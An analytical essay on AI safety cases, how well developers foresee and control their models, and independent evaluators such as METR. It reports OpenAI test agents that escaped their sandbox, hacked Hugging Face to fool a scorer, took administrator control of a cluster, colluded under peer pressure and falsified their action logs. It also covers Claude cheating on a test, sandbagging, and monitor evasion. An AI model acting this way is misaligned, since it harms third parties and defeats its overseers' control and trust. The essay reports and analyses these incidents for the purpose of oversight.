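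Researchers have proposed several kinds of safety case for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites sketches including one based on a model's inability to carry out serious cyberattacks and one based on controls that would contain a model even if it tried to do harm. Google DeepMind has made a safety case based on inability for scheming, which means knowingly deceiving developers to pursue aims the developers do not share. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that cannot do these things very likely cannot scheme successfully. They applied the argument to the latest Gemini models of the time.

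This argument is sensible because it does not require anyone to know a model's aims, but it no longer holds once a new model passes the tests. It also depends on models trying their best, since a model that deliberately underperformed would look harmless. Li and colleagues say that any safety case built on tests a model can easily recognise must allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use.

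General-purpose AI also fits poorly with the definition of a safety case. A reactor has one purpose and a known site, while people use the same AI model to write poems, run businesses and search software for weaknesses. A developer could write a separate case for each dangerous use, like the cyberattack sketch, but would then need a reason to think it had identified every dangerous use.

Other critics say that the method itself encourages wishful thinking. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and should instead look for ways it could do harm. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed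 the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers in its design.

Safety cases may still be useful despite that failure, because a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the two teams repeatedly criticizing each other's arguments. An outsider could learn a lot from this exchange, especially from the objections that the first team failed to answer.

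### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a dilemma that makes this question more urgent. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

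The limits of testing make the first half of the dilemma worse for AI. The best evidence about rare failures comes from very wide use, and by then businesses have rebuilt their work around the product and rivals have released their own versions. A company can still withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers can reduce the dilemma by releasing a system in stages, first to a few users with little at stake and then to more as evidence builds up. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 3,000 independent tasks and sees no serious failure. It can then be fairly confident that the rate of serious failure on such tasks is below one in a thousand, and might allow 30,000 tasks at the next stage. This works for failures that are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. It offers much less protection against a system that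 behaves well until it has enough power to do great harm, or against a failure too large to recover from.

Littlewood and Strigini saw only a few honest options when a system's safety requirement is too strict for anyone to verify. Society can refuse to use the system, use it with limited confidence that it is safe enough, or accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They thought society should accept a weaker requirement only through an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, rather than stretch the technical evidence to avoid that decision. An AI company that calls an unproven system safe has accepted a weaker requirement on the public's behalf without saying so.

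## How well have AI developers foreseen and controlled their own systems?

When nobody can prove in advance that a system is safe, its developers' past performance matters more. They need to foresee what the system might do and control it well enough to prevent harm. A company can do one without the other, for example by predicting a danger correctly but leaving the safeguard switched off.

### Forecasting progress and forecasting harm

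AI company leaders have recently been better than most people at predicting how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

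Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

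Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

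Nobody can score the longer-term forecasts yet. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. If these groups are still making the mistake Todd found, the real date will be earlier.

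Company leaders have advantages over other forecasters. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their forecasts partly describe their own plans. Because optimism attracts investors, they also have a reason to predict fast progress, and anyone who habitually does so will score well when progress is unusually fast. An eighteen-month record covers only one such period, even if it includes many predictions.

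Developers who can predict what models will be able to do are better placed to prevent harm. If they expect hacking skills to improve, for example, they can strengthen their defences in time. But harm also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities, which safeguards are running, and how staff respond to a warning, none of which benchmark scores measure. Even when OpenAI directly forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

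### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In this test, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, on isolated virtual computers with no internet access. The company had tested the isolation beforehand, but it let the agents use an internal service for installing software. It also ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

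OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in the software service. The unsolved 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

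Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. However, they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the flags they already had would have passed.

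The agents got in by combining publicly available login credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One held back from what it called unauthorised harm, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. A model can evidently recognise the right course and still abandon it under pressure from other models.

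Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were partly false because agents had substituted a different command for the one they appeared to run. The tampering they saw was all small in scale, but developers depend on such records to learn what an agent did.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it. By late May an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

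On 4 July the agents crashed the software service by overloading it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or see its significance. But other staff had identified the board eight days before the company opened its investigation of the crash. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI conceded in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote only that they "could have" in the technical report it published the same day.

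Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were behind the attack. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July, an alert about unusual credential use led to the investigation that uncovered the agents. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

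OpenAI had foreseen much of this in general terms. Its researchers had spent a decade studying reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in an unintended way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment, carried out a few months before the attack, of the danger from misaligned agents inside four AI companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It seems not to have expected that agents with separate tasks would work together and chain together enough small flaws to get out.

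The monitors were not running during these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. These results suggest that OpenAI lost control largely because it left its existing protections off during some of its most dangerous work. But OpenAI ran both checks itself, and confirming them was outside Wijk and colleagues' remit. OpenAI also ran them after it knew what to look for, so its monitoring may still miss a new kind of attack.

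### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

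OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is isolating its test computers more strictly and training models to stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

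That last rule most directly addresses the failure in June. The alert on 27 June was genuine, and pausing the test then might have prevented the attack two weeks later. But the rule helps only if someone classifies the alert as severe, and the staff on call in June evidently did not consider it severe.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has disclosed failures of its own, though none nearly as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on a test of web searching by decrypting the answers. This was similar to the cheating by OpenAI's agents, but Claude did not break into another company.

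A more serious lapse involved filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had foreseen the danger and built a safeguard, but had not applied it to some work done on its own behalf. A missing filter can lead to injury only if somebody asks for dangerous help, but an eleven-month gap suggests that nobody was regularly checking whether the filters were on.

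In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed the gap and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) justifies the new rating by arguing that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment already known should do little harm. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that a model has a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If one did, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends more on the belief that no such misalignment exists than on confidence that Anthropic could contain it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would weaken the evidence for that belief.

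### An early warning that is hard to read

The report also covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Faster progress leaves less time to find one model's faults before the next arrives, though it is not a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic's policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that reaching this threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation to be a plausible cause.

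In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic is more credible because METR had disagreed with it before. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the fuller study behind the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

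*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold of two.

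By October most of the METR team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult they assumed the tasks were. The threshold is near the middle of that range, so it isn't possible to tell from the benchmark scores whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, concluded that it had. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

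Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress depends on computing power and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten, though this is very uncertain. Safety researchers can use the same tools, but the people who weigh a warning and decide whether to stop a test, as OpenAI's staff did in June, may not be able to decide ten times faster.

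The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some outside experts, including METR's team, had not expected so much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Dario Amodei had been warning about this acceleration since September. On this question, too, a company leader judged the pace of progress better than many outsiders.

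### How well do developers understand their models?

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's models. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

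The team also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious limitation because developers can train a model on only a tiny share of the situations it will encounter.

Kutasov and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test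 could have thought this method made the models safer in general.

Unwanted behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI believes that training some agents to work together on shared tasks led others to communicate without permission. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy it. The training process rewarded the copy, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This evidence was available before the attack, but OpenAI understood its importance only afterwards.

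### The case for the developers

The harm so far has been small compared with the catastrophes that AI leaders warn about. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. It ran without the protections that customers' versions have. It would be unfair to judge ChatGPT by the prototype's behavior.

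But the harm stayed limited largely because the agents were trying to pass a test, so the low harm is weaker evidence of OpenAI's control than it first appears. The agents held credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and later controlled part of OpenAI's research network. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done much more damage in the eight days between the break-in and the alert that exposed them.

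OpenAI's record on repairs is mixed. It moved quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. It also accepted what it called significant cost and delays to its research. But its repairs earlier in July had kept the agents off the internet for only about two days.

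The companies also deserve credit for disclosure. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the attack, and it brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still going on. Wijk and colleagues called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI would have struggled to hide the incident, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had itself found traces of OpenAI's systems while investigating.

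Anthropic's admission about its filters is better evidence of candour, because outsiders probably would not have found out otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing alarming information when it did not have to. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to admit them all. He took the report as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

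## Can outside evaluators check AI companies for the public?

Anthropic's August risk report is reassuring only if, as Mowshowitz put it, the company did not silently leave out the worst. People who read only the public version cannot check whether it did. METR could partly check this because Anthropic also showed it a private version. METR then told the public how the two versions differed.

In outside evaluation, an independent organisation examines evidence that the public cannot see or interpret, and reports back. John Hardwig's layperson, B, can then believe an evaluator, C, instead of relying on the company, A, for claims about its own product. This helps only if B has better grounds for believing C than for believing A. For example, C might have less to gain from a wrong answer, or might publish more of the evidence.

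An outside evaluator can see information that a company keeps secret and supply expertise that most people lack, but it cannot test a model that does not exist yet or report evidence that nobody has. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra, giving a personal view and not METR's, thinks outside investigators should act more like scientists, thinking up ways the systems might be dangerous and looking for evidence.

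### How much evaluators get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Assessing practices matters because a model can do well in tests while the company makes mistakes. For example, testing a finished Claude model would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The proposal's many contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which already do this kind of work and could expect more of it.

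How much an evaluator can learn depends on the access the company gives it. An evaluator with the least access uses the same model as any customer. It can find out whether the model gives dangerous answers, but only after release, and may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

Companies sometimes give evaluators access before release. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*, METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days with the model and could read its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on Anthropic's information and earlier trends. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final wording. Evaluators learn much more this way than by testing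 a model as customers, but the company provides most of the new evidence and can influence how they describe it.

Evaluators can attack a company's internal defences to find problems that tests of a finished model would not reveal. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises of this kind in 2026. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring at OpenAI, and had discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

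Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company much as employees do, can ask follow-up questions, find problems nobody thought to mention, and see whether people still follow the safety rules when no inspection is due. Short visits are less useful for this because companies, like AI models, may behave better when they know someone is testing them.

### The promises of September 2026

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He wanted them to check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said at the time that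 he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks on each company, including evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight by its board. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

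The companies gave up very little by signing, so their signatures are almost no evidence of their intentions. A company would have signed whether it planned to show its evaluators everything or nothing important. The accord does give outsiders questions to ask later, such as which evaluator each company chose and what that evaluator was free to publish.

Anthropic answered some of these questions on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and must be independent, which rules out owning shares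 in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic also admitted that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The public has a much stronger interest in keeping instructions for a weapon secret than in protecting a company's lead over its rivals.

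### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what deep access can do for the public. The work started a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It called its access to internal data "unprecedented".

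METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Its main estimate was that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a rate of about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The estimate used Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration was not real, since understating earlier progress makes later improvement look larger.

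On the second question, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it was very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before:

1 + 0.2 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.18.

METR thought it could rule out growth in training compute as the explanation. It also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. As METR understood it, AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life". Evidence like this comes from employees' own accounts, so METR, like everyone else, partly had to believe what it was told. But it was better placed than most to judge those accounts, because it could compare them with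 the data and with each other.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

That right is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell an edited report from a complete one. Suppose an evaluator finds nine reassuring facts and one alarming one, and the company deletes the alarming one. Readers will feel safer than they should unless the evaluator can say that its conclusion depends on something missing. With that warning, they can give the remaining facts less weight.

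METR used its right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or the main text described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

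Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This makes sense if one accepts Amodei's view that AI is advancing too fast, since publishing Anthropic's methods would help other developers speed up too. But a company that wanted to protect its profits or hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR has seen the redacted passages and could tell the public which ones it thinks should stay secret. It has not always made such judgments. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

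Redaction doesn't always make an evaluation much less useful. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it removed some details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said afterwards that these removals had not affected the conclusions. The material missing from the assessment of Anthropic, however, included most of the best evidence.

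METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. So readers have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means as well as its honesty, and a different team might have interpreted the evidence differently.

Cotra had drawn this distinction six weeks earlier, arguing that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying outright, but that as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence on hard scientific questions and form their own views rather than rely on evaluators' judgement. The most important part of METR's assessment of Anthropic did not meet that standard. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which Cotra took part in, came closer, though the investigators also withheld their code and prompts.

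Even so, METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. It compared both versions of the August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this conclusion two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. That shows some independence, but the finding was not entirely unwelcome to Anthropic, since Amodei had already said that progress was accelerating and investors may find fast progress attractive. METR's independence would face a harder test if, just before a major launch, it found that one of Anthropic's most important safeguards did not work.

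### Government testers

Governments can also check AI companies for the public, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. In principle, these bodies have advantages over METR because they need no donations, they can handle classified information about weapons, and elected politicians can hold them accountable.

In May 2026 the US government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) calls this a policy shift by an administration that had preferred to leave the industry alone, although officials said the agreements were renegotiated from ones made under Joe Biden. CGTN (2026) attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company had declined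 to release it publicly.

An executive order in June then required a framework for reviewing advanced models. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and briefed Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a few days later. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the framework's threshold is classified. On the day of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Companies not invited to the briefing might have had to decide whether to take part without having read the framework.

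There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help someone carry one out, and a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But secrecy about the rules is harder to defend. Suppose the government tests a model under this framework and the company releases it a month later. The public cannot tell whether the model passed easily, whether the standard was strict, or whether officials objected and the company went ahead anyway, as a voluntary scheme allows. A statement that the government has tested the model would then add very little to the company's assurance.

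Governments also have a stake in the results. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. An official who concluded that a leading American model was too dangerous to release would have to report this to someone who wants the model to succeed. METR has less authority than CAISI, but it has published much more so far.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during the British institute's security testing in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The incident shows that evaluators can lose control of the models they test, as OpenAI did, and that access to a powerful model is risky no matter who has it. The institute published a report on the incident, which is some evidence that it will admit bad news.

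### Friends, funders and tokens

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile assessment of METR's role, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Under auditing standards, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

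Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Some of METR's money is also indirectly connected to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges says that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof.

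METR discloses its ties and the tokens it receives, and it says it used the tokens for the Anthropic assessment mostly to analyse data. An evaluator also has to use a model to test it, so free tokens are partly a form of access. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make any one gift less important to it. Its conduct is a stronger defence than any of these points. In its critical review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) publicly reported that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which an evaluator that was merely a friend of the company would probably have left out.

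Still, disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Friendship probably has the most influence on small decisions that outsiders don't see, such as whether to ask one more question or how strongly to word a doubt. It would be reasonable for METR to accept Gyges's suggestion and pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

A shared outlook is harder to disclose. Many people at METR and Anthropic move in the same circles and worry about the same catastrophes. That probably does not make METR complacent about them, and may make it more alert to them than an accounting firm would be. But it could lead METR and Anthropic to overlook the same things, or to agree too readily that a careful company should keep building AI. Evaluators from other backgrounds would help, which supports Anthropic's decision to work with several organisations.

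METR is also very small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, only some of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement describing METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to respond to all of developers' safety claims. New money will help, but people who can do this work are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

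### Access by permission

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges argues that METR's staff know their access can be withdrawn, and that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers. An evaluator that depends on the company for access may soften its criticism in order to be invited back.

A company that threw an evaluator out would invite suspicion. METR, for example, could announce that it had lost access, and people would reasonably wonder what it had been about to find. METR also doesn't depend on one company, since it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But an evaluator known for embarrassing companies might lose access to several at once, and a company can limit access without ending it, for instance by answering questions slowly.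 Employees who talk to evaluators can also come under pressure. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, though OpenAI denies that safety concerns were behind the dismissals.

When access is voluntary, a company with something to hide is less likely to invite an evaluator, so the companies outsiders can judge best may be the ones that least needed checking. The public should therefore know when a company refuses, even though a refusal doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Only a legal requirement would solve the problem completely, because evaluators would then keep their access even if a company disliked their last report. Amodei has asked for such a requirement for the other frontier companies, and it would make sense for it to cover Anthropic too.

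### Who checks the evaluator?

If the public cannot check Anthropic, it may not be able to check METR either. It could ask another organisation to check METR, but then it would have to trust that organisation, and so on without end.

Evaluators make mistakes that affect others. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. An evaluator with employee-like access to several frontier companies would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted the companies' secrets.

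The public does not need an endless series of checkers if it can compare several that do not depend on one another. Suppose one in five of a company's safety claims is false, and an evaluator endorses every true claim and catches 90% of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, it will endorse 80 true ones and 2 false ones, so about 2.4% of the claims it endorses are false. If friendship or a shared outlook means it catches only half of the false claims, it will endorse 10 of them, and the figure rises to about 11%.

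Suppose the public asks a second, equally good evaluator. If it examines the company's evidence afresh and makes its mistakes independently, it will catch 90% of the false claims that got past the first, and only about 0.25% of the claims both endorse will be false. If it only reads the first evaluator's report and finds it well argued, it will probably let the same false claims through, and the figure will stay at about 2.4%. Two evaluators with the same friends, funders and training will fall between these two cases. The public therefore gains more from a second evaluator that examines the company than from one that examines only METR.

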